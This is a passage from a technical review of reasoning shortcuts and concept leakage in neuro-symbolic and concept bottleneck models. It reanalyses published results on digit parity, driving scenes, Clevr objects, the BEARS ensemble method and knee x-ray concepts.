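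Concept annotations improved the concept, inference and collapse scores. None of the three unsupervised remedies, even in combination, improved the concept or inference scores at a given level of annotation. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, both alone and with the other two, but the resulting models, like SENN, used more symbols without getting the digits right.

Rule supervision didn't help either, even though it removes 188 of the 192 shortcuts on the three-digit task. The remaining four all merge digits, which is the kind of solution these networks tend to find anyway, so the number of shortcuts is evidently a poor guide to what a network will learn.

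The failure of reconstruction is harder to reconcile with the theory, since perfect reconstruction should leave no shortcuts on this task. The style variables may have encoded the digit's identity. The reconstruction penalty may also have been too weak. Its weight was only 0.01, against 1 for entropy and 0.1 for contrastive learning, although weights on different penalties are not directly comparable. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

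Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning is the only remedy with even a partial benefit. They must mean among remedies that don't use concept annotations, since annotations helped on every measure. Marconato and colleagues likewise say that finding effective remedies with low annotation costs is an open problem.

### One labelled image per concept

A more recent approach reduces the annotation cost to a single image for each concept value. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, call their method Soft-PNet. It needs a known rule, so it targets concept correctness only. For digits, it works as follows:

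1. Take one labelled image of each digit, and add three slightly rotated, shifted or stretched copies of it.
2. Let the network turn each image into a list of 64 numbers. The average of the four lists for a digit is its *prototype*.
3. For a new image, compute its distance to every prototype. The smaller the distance, the higher the probability of that digit.
4. Before training, use the rule to list the digit pairs that are possible for each label. If the label is a sum of 10, there are nine of them, from (1, 9) to (9, 1).
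5. During training, score the possible pairs with the prototype probabilities, and train the network towards the best one. A random search keeps proposing other pairs with the same sum.

The network also trains on the labelled images throughout, which keeps the prototypes apart. It uses these images to choose among the pairs that the rule allows.

Galván-López and colleagues tested the method on a task called MNIST-EvenOdd. Despite the name, its label is the sum, not the parity. Shortcuts arise because training contains only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each made of two even or two odd digits. For example, an extractor can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and still get every training sum of even digits right. When the extractor reads each digit separately, 36 readings fit the training sums. In principle, the correct reading of one even and one odd digit is enough to identify the true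 one, so ten labelled images are more than is logically necessary.

Each test pair has one even and one odd digit, a combination that never occurs in training. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Digits correct | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding, without labelled images | 27% ± 11 | 5% ± 5 |
| Earlier prototype method | 85% ± 17 | 74% ± 30 |
| Soft-PNet | 96% ± 6 | 93% ± 12 |

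The earlier prototype method, by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), also uses one labelled image per digit, but developers must derive a new training objective from the rule for every task. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the large spread in its results to runs that ended in shortcuts. Soft-PNet uses the same kind of objective for every task and took 60 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 70 for the earlier method.

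The two prototype methods were about equally good on two other tasks. In the first, deciding whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku filled with handwritten digits is valid, Soft-PNet recognised 98.6% of the digits, the earlier method 98.8%, and soft grounding only 32%. Some of soft grounding's errors may be harmless, because renaming the four digits consistently keeps every valid Sudoku valid, and Galván-López and colleagues don't mention aligning the learned digits with the true ones. In the second task, which used patterns of coloured shapes, the two prototype methods got 90.3% and 91.5% of the shapes and colours right.

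Galván-López and colleagues also removed parts of Soft-PNet on the Sudoku task. Performance fell most when the method kept only one candidate per board, with digit accuracy dropping to 73% and the F1 score for valid and invalid boards dropping from 88% to 3%. When the prototypes no longer scored the candidates, digit accuracy fell to 90% and the F1 score to 32%, yet they call this the most damaging change. Leaving out the random search made almost no difference.

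A labelled image of a 4 directly fixes only how the model reads that image. The method relies on other 4s ending up closer to it than to the labelled images of other digits. This is plausible for digits but less certain for a concept such as "obstacle", whose examples look very different from one another. All three tasks supply the rule, so the experiments don't show whether the method would also work with a learned table. In principle, it would have a good chance on the parity task, because the labels for all 100 pairs determine the table once every digit has its own symbol.

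## Parity with missing digit pairs: right concepts, wrong reasoning

When training covers all 100 digit pairs and every digit has its own symbol, the parity labels determine the whole table. Bortolotti and colleagues also built a biased version of the task, whose training set omits the quarter of pairs in which an even digit is followed by an odd one. These pairs appear only in a separate test set, which makes them out-of-distribution.

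Every digit still occurs in both positions during training, and the extractor reads each image separately. An extractor that has learned to read a 2 and a 7 can therefore read a 2 followed by a 7. The pair is new only to the inference layer, which combines the digits.

### Twenty-five undetermined cells

There are 5 × 5 = 25 missing pairs. If the extractor reads every digit correctly, the training labels determine 75 cells of the table and leave the other 25 free, so 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 tables fit the training data perfectly. Only the table with "odd" in all 25 free cells is correct, and the others are joint reasoning shortcuts with perfect concepts. A table with random labels in the free cells would get half of the missing pairs right on average. Neither more images of the familiar pairs nor more concept labels would help.

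With only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the missing pairs are (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the solutions are again few enough to count by hand. As before, a solution is a reading combined with a table.

| Supervision | Solutions that fit the seven training pairs | With the intended semantics | Correct on both missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 408 | 6 | 198 |
| annotate every digit | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| teach the rule for the seven training pairs | 20 | 2 | 10 |
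| teach the rule for all nine pairs | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| annotate every digit and teach all nine pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Annotating the digits removes 404 of the 408 solutions, but three of the remaining four get at least one missing pair wrong.

By contrast, when the complete rule is taught, all six remaining solutions label the missing pairs correctly, but four of them merge 0 and 2. The training labels force odd and even digits to have symbols of opposite parity, and under the true rule two such symbols give "odd" in either order. The same argument applies to all ten digits, so a model with the true rule built in, such as DeepProbLog, can label the new pairs correctly while misreading the digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.59 on the biased task, compared with 0.43 when training covered all pairs. The theory does not explain this difference, because under a fixed rule both training sets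 allow the same readings of the digits.

### Subtraction instead of addition

Bortolotti and colleagues describe a shortcut in which both the concepts and the reasoning are wrong. The extractor outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and the inference layer subtracts the second output from the first. A difference of 1 means "odd" and 0 means "even".

| Digits | In training? | Difference | True label |
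|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | yes | 0 − 0 = 0 | even |
| 3, 5 | yes | 1 − 1 = 0 | even |
| 7, 2 | yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | odd |
| 2, 7 | no | 0 − 1 = −1 | odd |

The first three answers are correct. The last, −1, is not a valid label, and Bortolotti and colleagues count it as an error. If the layer subtracted modulo 2, −1 would equal 1 and the answer would be right. A trained classifier can output only "even" or "odd".

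Trained only on the labels, the bottleneck model had a label F1 of 0.99 on the familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. Random guessing would get about half of the missing pairs right, so the model must have learned something that makes it reliably wrong on them.

Part of the explanation is concept collapse. If the extractor detects only parity, all 25 missing pairs lead to the same cell of the table, so the model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The published results for this run don't include a collapse score, but three variants of the model trained on the same biased data scored between 0.76 and 0.80, which means they used about two of the ten symbols. Two of these variants received concept annotations for a fifth of the digit pairs, evidently without effect.

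Collapse alone doesn't explain why the shared cell contains the wrong label. If its label were random in each run, all five runs would get it wrong only once in 32 times. A likely reason is that the three familiar kinds of pair fit a very simple rule. Suppose the layer gives each digit a score, adds the two scores and outputs "odd" if the total s is positive. Then

s(even, odd) = s(even, even) + s(odd, odd) − s(odd, even).

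On the right, the first two totals are negative and the third is positive, so the result is negative and the label is "even". Any additive rule that fits the familiar pairs therefore gets every missing pair wrong, so no additive rule can represent parity on all four kinds of pair.

The bottleneck model could have learned parity, because its layer has a weight for every combination of two digits. But adding scores was enough to fit the training data. This agrees with Bortolotti and colleagues, who attribute such failures to simplicity bias and observe that inference layers often learn functions much simpler than the true rule. The label frequencies may also contribute, since two thirds of the training pairs are labeled "even".

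### Right concepts are not enough

Bortolotti and colleagues then gave the bottleneck model full concept annotations, full rule supervision, or both. The results are averages over five runs, and the last column gives the spread of the most variable score in each row.

| Concept annotations | Rule supervision | F1(Y), familiar pairs | F1(Y), missing pairs | F1(β), familiar pairs | F1(β), missing pairs | Largest spread |
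|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 | ±0.07 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 | ±0.08 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 | ±0.14 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 | ±0.27 |

The scores for the missing pairs need careful interpretation because the true label of all these pairs is "odd". The appendix describes a plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels, but a single wrong "even" would push that average below 0.5, so the score of 0.97 must come from a different average. A score of 0.40 means that 40% of the predicted labels are correct if this other average is equivalent to accuracy, but only about a quarter if it is the F1 for "odd" alone.

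The model with full concept annotations and no rule supervision is the clearest case of wrong reasoning in these experiments. It labels the familiar pairs almost perfectly but gets most of the missing ones wrong. The table has no concept scores, so it doesn't directly show that the concepts are right. But the fully supervised model has the same annotations and labels nearly all the missing pairs correctly, so its extractor must at least distinguish odd from even digits in those images. The errors of the model without rule supervision therefore probably come from its inference layer. That layer's F1(β) of 0.31 on the missing pairs, measured without the extractor, supports this.

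Annotations still raised the label score on the missing pairs from 0.01 to 0.40. When every digit has its own symbol, the missing pairs correspond to 25 cells of the reasoning table, some of which can be right by chance. But the finer concepts make the reasoning harder to learn. An extractor that detects only parity leaves one cell undetermined, and a single labelled example of a missing pair would be enough to correct it, whereas a freely learned table over ten separate digits needs an example for each of the 25 missing pairs.

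### Two puzzling results with rule supervision

Only the fully supervised model has acceptable labels on the missing pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from its F1(β) of 0.69 that even this model lacks the intended semantics. But once the concepts are right and the labels are right for every combination, the table is fully determined, so F1(β) should be close to 0.97 too. F1(β) also measures exactly what rule supervision trains, which is giving the right label for definite concept values. The runs differed greatly on this test, with a spread of 0.27, although their label scores were almost the same.

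With rule supervision alone, F1(β) is only 0.56 on the familiar pairs and 0.58 on the missing ones. The layer may have learned the rule and the alignment may have scrambled its test inputs, though Bortolotti and colleagues do not propose this interpretation. If the extractor uses only two symbols, most of the matching between digits and symbols is arbitrary. With a random one-to-one matching, a perfect parity table would give the right label for 56% of the pairs on average, whether familiar or missing. The measured scores are close to this, but so is the 0.55 from the model without rule supervision, so the agreement is weak evidence.

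The label score of 0.01 is harder to reconcile with this interpretation. If the layer had learned the complete rule and the extractor gave definite outputs, the model would label every missing pair correctly, as in the three-digit count. So the interpretation can be right only if the extractor gives mixed outputs. In the example below, the extractor outputs symbol 0 for every even digit and an equal mix of symbols 0 and 1 for every odd digit. A positive score means "odd".

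| First symbol, second symbol | Score for definite symbols | Kind of pair | Score for the extractor's outputs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −20 | even, even | −20 | even |
| 1, 1 | −90 | odd, odd | −10 | even |
| 1, 0 | +60 | odd, even | +20 | odd |
| 0, 1 | +10 | even, odd | −5 | **even** |

This layer gives the right parity in all four cases when the symbols are definite. With the extractor's actual outputs, it labels the three familiar kinds of pair correctly but gets the missing kind wrong. For example, an even digit followed by an odd one gives the average of −20 and +10, which is −5.

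Another possibility is that rule supervision did not include the missing pairs. The appendix says that Bortolotti and colleagues supervised all combinations for MNIST-Add, but it doesn't specify which ones they supervised for the biased parity task. Their formal analysis considers only combinations that occur in the training data. If they supervised the rule only for the 75 pairs seen in training, the model could assign any label to the missing pairs, which would explain the label score of 0.01 with rule supervision alone. It would not explain the fully supervised model's 0.97, because correct concepts and the training labels already determine the rule for those 75 pairs.

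If they taught all 100 pairs, the 0.97 is expected, but the F1(β) of 0.69 is not. Neither assumption easily explains both rows. Concept scores for each row, and an F1(β) without alignment for the models with annotated concepts, would help settle the question. Until then, the 0.69 is weak evidence that full supervision failed to teach the rule.

### Correlated concepts

The missing pairs create a correlation between the two digits. In the training set, the second digit is odd only if the first is odd too. If all 75 pairs are equally common, the correlation between "first digit odd" and "second digit odd" is 0.5.

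Stronger correlations leave the inference layer even more freedom. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the layer can use either of them, regardless of the true rule. Suppose pedestrians and red lights always appear together in the driving data. The training examples then contain only two combinations, "neither" and "both", and four rules fit the labels: stop for a red light, stop for a pedestrian, stop for either, or stop only for both. Even with perfect concept annotations, these examples can't show which rule is correct. Adding a lone pedestrian labeled "stop" would rule out the first and last rules, and adding a lone red light with the same label would leave only "stop for either".

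In theory, one example of each missing combination is enough if the model fits the data perfectly, but in practice rare examples have little influence on training. If lone pedestrians appear in one image out of 1,000, a model that gets only those images wrong is still 99.9% accurate.

In *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention*, Enouen and Galhotra propose a remedy for models that rely on such correlations. An expert inspects the model's explanations and removes the concepts that should not affect the label. The model can then be retrained on a data set rebalanced according to a graph of the causal relations. They report that this method clearly outperforms earlier concept-based methods when the proportions of groups change between training and use.

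Biased parity would be a difficult case for this approach. Both digits affect the label, so the expert has no concept to remove. Rebalancing can give rare combinations more weight, but it can't supply the label for a combination that never occurs.

Knowing something about the form of the rule would help. If the developer knows that the order of the digits doesn't matter, the layer can use the same cell for (2, 7) and (7, 2). Every missing pair then shares its cell with one seen in training, so if the concepts are correct, only one table is possible instead of 2²⁵. This constraint also excludes the subtraction shortcut, because subtraction depends on the order. Bortolotti and colleagues plan to study constraints on the inference layer.

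### New combinations and new kinds of image

A model with the intended semantics labels every combination of concepts correctly, including those absent from training. Bortolotti and colleagues nevertheless warn that avoiding joint shortcuts does not by itself guarantee robustness out of distribution. The two statements are compatible because the first covers new combinations of digits but not unfamiliar handwriting, which a model may misread even if its table gives the right parity for every digit pair.

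When the table is learned freely, even one missing combination would allow a joint shortcut like the one-error model. A task without joint shortcuts therefore can't have any new combinations, and the remaining risk comes from new kinds of image or a change in the rule.

Conversely, a joint shortcut doesn't always cause errors on new combinations. In the three-digit task with two missing pairs, 192 of the 402 shortcuts label both missing pairs correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say only that joint shortcuts make failure much more likely. Marconato and colleagues add that wrong concepts can also cause problems in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another.

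The two kinds of novelty also differ in whether a user can correct the resulting errors. If unfamiliar handwriting makes the extractor misread a digit, the user can replace it with the correct digit, and a correct inference layer that uses only the concepts will then give the right label. Real models may not respond so well. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues studied such corrections on out-of-distribution inputs and found a weakness in current concept-based models, which they attribute to leakage.

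When the extractor reads a new combination correctly but the table gives it the wrong label, the user can't fix the label by correcting concepts, because the concepts are already right.

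## Object scenes and driving scenes: concepts confused because the rule treats them alike

The rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" gives both concepts the same role, so we can't tell from correct labels which one a model has detected. The swapping and merging extractors described at the start are two of many that give correct labels. A scene with neither concept leads to "go", and a scene with a pedestrian, a red light, or both leads to "stop". An extractor that sees the whole image can map each of the three kinds of "stop" scene to any of the three without changing a label. This gives 3³ = 27 possible maps, of which one is correct.

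Only the swap relies on the kind of symmetry that Takemura and colleagues describe. Merging works whenever several combinations share a label.

### A new rule exposes the confusion

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues add an exception to the rule so that the vehicle may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. Suppose an engineer installs the new rule in an ambulance but reuses an extractor trained under the old one. The table shows the resulting decisions in an emergency for three faulty extractors.

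| In the scene | Correct decision | Swaps the concepts | Calls both "red light" | Calls both "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go | go | go |
| pedestrian only | stop | **go** | **go** | stop |
| red light only | go | **stop** | go | **stop** |
| both | stop | stop | **go** | stop |

As before, the swapping extractor sends the ambulance towards a lone pedestrian. The extractor that calls everything "pedestrian" makes a milder mistake, since its ambulance waits at red lights but never endangers anyone. All three extractors produced perfect labels under the old rule, so the engineer could not have used those labels to tell which ones were dangerous.

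Only 4 of the 27 maps lead to the correct decision in every emergency scene. All four detect every pedestrian. They differ only in whether they also report a red light when a pedestrian is present, which neither rule depends on. Training on both rules would therefore make the pedestrian concept reliable but leave the red-light concept partly undetermined.

### Real streets

Bortolotti and colleagues tested two models on BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from driving videos with almost 16,000 training images and about 4,500 test images. Each frame has yes-or-no labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 concepts that explain them. Nine concepts concern driving on or stopping, and six concern each turn. The main rules are:

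- A green light, moving traffic ahead or a clear road means "move forward".
- A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means "stop". An obstacle can be a car, a person, a rider or something else.
- The car can turn if at least one of three concepts favours the turn and none of three others, such as an obstacle on that side, prevents it.

Further rules require that a clear road has no obstacles, that red excludes green, and that stopping excludes moving forward. The nine concepts for driving on or stopping have 512 possible combinations. Only 64 satisfy all these rules, and 60 of those lead to "stop". A model can therefore confuse concepts in far more ways than in the two-concept example and still predict "stop" correctly.

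A green light with a person on the road is not among the 64, because the rules as printed would require the car both to move forward and not to. Real streets contain such scenes, so the assumption that the concepts determine the label can hold only approximately here.

In the digit experiments, processing each image separately limited shortcuts, but a street scene doesn't divide into one part per concept. An object detector turns the whole frame into a list of 2,048 numbers, from which the extractor predicts all 21 concepts. Models that learn a complete table would need at least four arrays of 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) cells, which made them too large to run. That left DeepProbLog, with its fixed rule, and the bottleneck model without concept annotations.

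| Model | Labels, F1(Y) | Concepts, F1(C) | Collapse, Cls(C) | Inference layer, F1(β) | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.88 | fixed | ±0.03 |
| Bottleneck model | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.42 | ±0.03 |

Both models lack the intended semantics. If the concept score averages over "present" and "absent", an extractor that always outputs "absent" for a concept found in a fifth of the images would also score 0.44.

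These results do not establish a joint shortcut, although Bortolotti and colleagues say they show the same trend as their other tasks. A joint shortcut fits the training labels perfectly, and label scores of 0.62 and 0.69 suggest these models are far from doing so. The models' concepts may be wrong partly because the images are hard or because training stopped at a poor solution. The appendix describes both models as sub-optimal.

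The bottleneck model's low collapse score is not a good sign either. If the score counts whole combinations, an extractor that gave almost every image its own random combination would also score near 0. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect the model's poor fit explains the low collapse. They expect a penalty for using many concepts would increase collapse, but have not tested this.

The inference score of 0.42 comes from 2,000 randomly sampled concept combinations. If they were drawn from all 2.1 million combinations, only about one in eight satisfies the printed rules, and the rest describe impossible scenes, such as a clear road with an obstacle on it. The published description doesn't specify whether the sample excludes these.

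### Earlier experiments with a fixed rule

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog on the same driving task with and without concept annotations. They also report results for a bottleneck model by Sawada and Nakamura, which learns extra unnamed concepts alongside the annotated ones.

| Model and training | Labels, F1(Y) | Concepts, F1(C) |
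|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DeepProbLog, labels and entropy term | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| DeepProbLog, labels and annotations | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| DeepProbLog, labels, annotations and entropy term | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Extractor trained on annotations only, then the fixed rule | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's bottleneck model | 0.708 | 0.621 |

Even with annotations, the concept score only reaches about 0.6, so 0.6 is a more realistic standard than 1 for the models without annotations. The table also shows that, with the rule held fixed, training on labels moved the extractor away from the annotated concepts but raised the label score from 0.648 to 0.714. This is more direct evidence that training on labels rewards wrong concepts than a low concept score alone would be.

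Some of the confusion comes from the annotations. In many frames where a left turn is allowed, they mark the concepts that would justify it as absent, so an extractor has to contradict them to get the label right. But the confusion matrices also show that, for some actions, DeepProbLog trained on labels alone mapped every true combination of concepts in the training set to a single predicted combination.

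The same study measured how often shortcuts occur in models that fit their labels. For each of three neuro-symbolic architectures, Marconato and colleagues trained new models until 30 had a likelihood of at least 0.95. On the parity of three bits, every model had learned a shortcut. On the addition of two digits, the share was between 83% and 100%. When the extractor processed each bit or digit separately, no model learned a shortcut on either task.

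Another experiment, similar to adding the emergency rule to the driving rule, gave models only three pairs of digits and had them predict the sum, the product or both. Their concept scores were practically 0 with the sum alone, between 0.38 and 0.78 with the product alone, and at least 0.98 with both. On the biased digit sums with 16 training pairs, no single remedy was enough. Combining reconstruction, entropy and some concept annotations raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.001 to 0.96. The same combination reached only 0.47 with an architecture that uses the rule as a training penalty and predicts the label with a separate neural layer.

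Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected tasks of this kind in a software library called rsbench, which also includes concept metrics and formal tools for checking whether a task allows shortcuts. They concluded that learning high-quality concepts is far from solved for both neural and neuro-symbolic models. The 2025 study by Bortolotti and colleagues took its data sets from rsbench but changed the driving model. In rsbench, DeepProbLog had a separate set of concepts for each action. The later study dropped this division because it would have fixed in advance how many concepts each action could use. DeepProbLog's driving scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

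### Rendered objects with almost perfect labels

Clevr, a set of computer-rendered scenes, avoids the problem of poor label scores. Its objects come in three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, which makes 96 kinds. Bortolotti and colleagues used 6,000 training images with two to four objects each and sorted them into three classes by rules that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting had proposed in 2021:

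| Class | The scene contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder |
| 2 | a small metal cube and a small sphere |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere |

These rules ignore most of the differences between objects. A large cube, for example, counts the same in any colour and either material. To apply all three rules, it is enough to distinguish seven groups: large cubes, large cylinders, small metal cubes, small yellow spheres, other small spheres, large blue spheres, and everything else. An extractor could give all objects in a group the same description without causing any wrong labels.

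An object detector cuts out the objects, and the extractor then processes each one separately. This prevents the extractor from mixing up different objects, but it can still assign the same concept to a red cube and a green one.

| Model | Labels, F1(Y) | Concepts, F1(C) | Collapse, Cls(C) | Inference layer, F1(β) | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | fixed | ±0.05 |
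| Bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 | ±0.09 |
| DPL\* | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 | ±0.04 |

These models have label scores of 0.99, so they fit the definition of a shortcut much more closely than the driving models do. Their concepts are also very poor. If the score averages over the four properties and all values are equally common, an extractor that described every object identically would score about 0.22.

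Bortolotti and colleagues measured the inference score of 0.01 on 100 random combinations out of about 86 million, so almost every one was new to the inference layer. They report that the learned rule does not generalise to such samples. In a related test, they taught the bottleneck model the true label for up to 500 sampled combinations, and its rule still failed to generalise.

Poor generalisation explains a low score, but not one as low as 0.01. With three equally common classes, random guessing scores 0.33 and always predicting the same class scores 0.17. Unequal classes could lower the score further. Among scenes of four random objects, only about one in 200 fits class 3, and almost two thirds fit no class. A layer that always predicted class 3 would score about 0.01 or less, but two different architectures are unlikely to settle on the rarest class in every run.

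The test may also have involved more than three possible answers. Because the full table would be too large, Bortolotti and colleagues split the inference layer into two stages. The first predicts individual properties, and the second combines them into descriptions such as "large cube" to predict the class. Guessing among 96 kinds of object would give a score of about 0.01, but they don't confirm that the test worked this way. With concept scores near 0.2, the translation into the model's symbols is also largely arbitrary. We therefore can't tell from the 0.01 what rule the layer learned, or how well it handles the symbols its own extractor produces.

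### Flagging doubtful concepts instead of correcting them

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, pursue the more modest goal of making the model uncertain about concepts that the labels cannot determine. Their method, BEARS, trains several extractors that interpret the concepts differently and averages their outputs.

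Suppose one extractor labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", another labels both "pedestrian", and each is fully confident. Their average is still certain about green lights, on which they agree, but for a lone pedestrian it gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each. Both combinations mean "stop", so the model still stops with probability 1. Under the emergency rule, one means "go" and the other "stop", so the model gives each action a probability of 0.5, which warns the ambulance instead of giving it a confident wrong decision.

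As in the parity example, a single model that treats the concepts as independent can't represent this average. If it gave each concept a probability of 0.5, it would give "neither" a probability of 0.25, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. An ensemble avoids this by averaging the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts.

BEARS trains its extractors one after another, and each new one maximises

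log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ × KL + γ₂ × entropy.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new extractor's concept probabilities differ from the ensemble average, which includes the new extractor. This term rewards interpretations that differ from those of the earlier extractors. The entropy term rewards uncertainty within the new extractor, and the two γ values weight these terms. In theory, covering every ambiguity may take as many extractors as there are maps that fit the labels. Five to ten were enough in the experiments, and training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

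Marconato and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on two tasks. One used sums of the digits 0 to 4, with training pairs that determine only the meaning of 0. The other was BDD-OIA.

| Task and output | DeepProbLog | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, familiar pairs: concepts | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Digit sums, familiar pairs: labels | 0.02 | 0.09 |
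| Digit sums, new pairs: concepts | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Digit sums, new pairs: labels | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Driving: all concepts jointly | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Driving: concepts for moving forward and stopping | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Driving: concepts for turning right | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Driving: concepts for turning left | 0.59 | 0.02 |

On the digit sums, BEARS correctly gave uncertain predictions for every digit except 0. On the driving task, an ordinary ensemble reduced the joint error only to 0.79, so using several extractors is not enough unless training also makes their concepts differ.

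A lower calibration error does not mean more accurate concepts. An extractor that is right half the time and always 50% confident is perfectly calibrated. An extractor's uncertainty can still show people where annotations would help most. In an experiment with coloured shapes, annotating 50 objects chosen by BEARS's uncertainty raised concept accuracy above 90%. Choosing the objects at random or by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty left it at around 75%.

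BEARS needs a known rule. Bortolotti and colleagues later adapted it to learned rules as bears\*, but the learned concepts were still poor on the parity task. The extractors in bears\* share one learned table, so their disagreement can reveal concepts that are ambiguous under that table but not an error in the table itself. A car that had learned to ignore pedestrians away from traffic lights could therefore have high confidence in its concepts and still not stop for a pedestrian. Bortolotti and colleagues did not run bears\* on driving scenes.

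## Annotated concepts that carry extra information

Most of the failures so far arose because the model was trained without concept annotations. A bottleneck model trained with them can still leak information through its concept outputs, which are probabilities. In the most common form of leakage, two probabilities both round to the correct "yes" but differ in a way that helps predict the label.

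Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens, which are equally common, and its only concept is "wing is black". Both birds have black wings, so the concept's true value doesn't help. But the extractor outputs 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. The inference layer turns this probability p into the score 100p − 94 and predicts "raven" if the score is positive.

| Bird | "Wing is black" | Rounded | Score | Label |
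|---|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 0.91 | yes | −3 | crow |
| raven | 0.97 | yes | +3 | raven |
| crow, after a user sets the concept to 1 | 1 | yes | +6 | **raven** |
| raven, after a user sets the concept to 1 | 1 | yes | +6 | raven |

Concept accuracy and label accuracy are both 100%. The explanation for either bird is that it has a black wing, which is true but can't be the reason for the label. If a user replaces 0.91 with the true value, the predicted label changes from crow to raven.

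Joint training favours this solution. An extractor that outputs 1 for every black wing has no concept error, but label predictions are then no better than chance, with an average loss of ln 2 = 0.69. The leaking model has a label loss of 0.05 and a concept loss of 0.06, so its total loss is lower unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, exceeds about 10. Even then, the extractor could output 0.991 and 0.997, and the layer could use weights ten times as large, which would give the same labels with a tenth of the concept loss. A higher λ therefore pushes the two values closer together without necessarily making them equal.

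### Leakage under the definition

For a black wing, the map α averages the two outputs and assigns 0.94 to "yes" and 0.06 to "no". Concept correctness requires a definite value, so the model doesn't satisfy the first equation, even though every concept is right after rounding.

However, an extractor that outputs 0.94 for every black wing would have the same α and leak nothing. The average shows that the outputs are not definite, but it does not show whether the differences between images carry information.

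The map β has a similar gap. It records the layer's output for a definite "yes" and a definite "no", but not that the output changes when a concept's probability goes from 0.91 to 0.97. A small neural network could give the true label for every definite combination of concepts, and so have a perfect F1(β), while still giving different outputs for those two probabilities.

The crow and raven task also breaks one of the theory's assumptions, because its concept doesn't determine the label. No model with this vocabulary could have the intended semantics. But leakage can occur even with a complete list of concepts, for example if the wing output also encodes eye colour.

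Rounding the extractor's outputs to definite values closes this channel. If the rounded outputs also match every annotation, they carry no information beyond the annotations. An extractor that makes mistakes can still leak information about the label, because the mistakes may be more common for one label than for another.

### The experiments of 2021

Researchers first documented leakage by giving models concepts that should have been little use. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues trained bottleneck models on the knee x-rays with one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from that concept's true value. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted grade, so lower is better.

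| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | Average of the ten | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single learned concept predicted overall severity nearly as well as all ten together, and far better than that concept's true value did. The score meant to grade one feature of the knee must also have carried information about overall severity.

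Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the other two kinds of training don't reward the extractor for encoding the label, and that their errors are close to those of the true concepts. But the sequential model's error was equal to or lower than that of the true value for all ten concepts. Its extractor never saw the grades, so it seems to have encoded some extra information without being rewarded for it.

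A second test, on the bird photographs, examined the inference layer. It compared the estimated influence of each concept on each species label with the influence in a model that received the true concepts. Agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. The joint model used a λ of only 0.01, so the annotations had little weight.

Their saliency maps are weaker evidence of leakage. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird even in the independently trained model, whose extractor wasn't trained to predict the species. Since all birds of a species share the same annotated wing pattern, any body part that reveals the species also predicts the pattern. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities*, a follow-up study, treats this as related to leakage but separate from it.

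Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more directly that leakage doesn't depend on joint training. They removed all 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the two concepts. Both concepts are false for every image, so their true values predict parity no better than chance (50%). With sequential training, the inference layer still predicted parity with 69% accuracy from the extractor's two probabilities.

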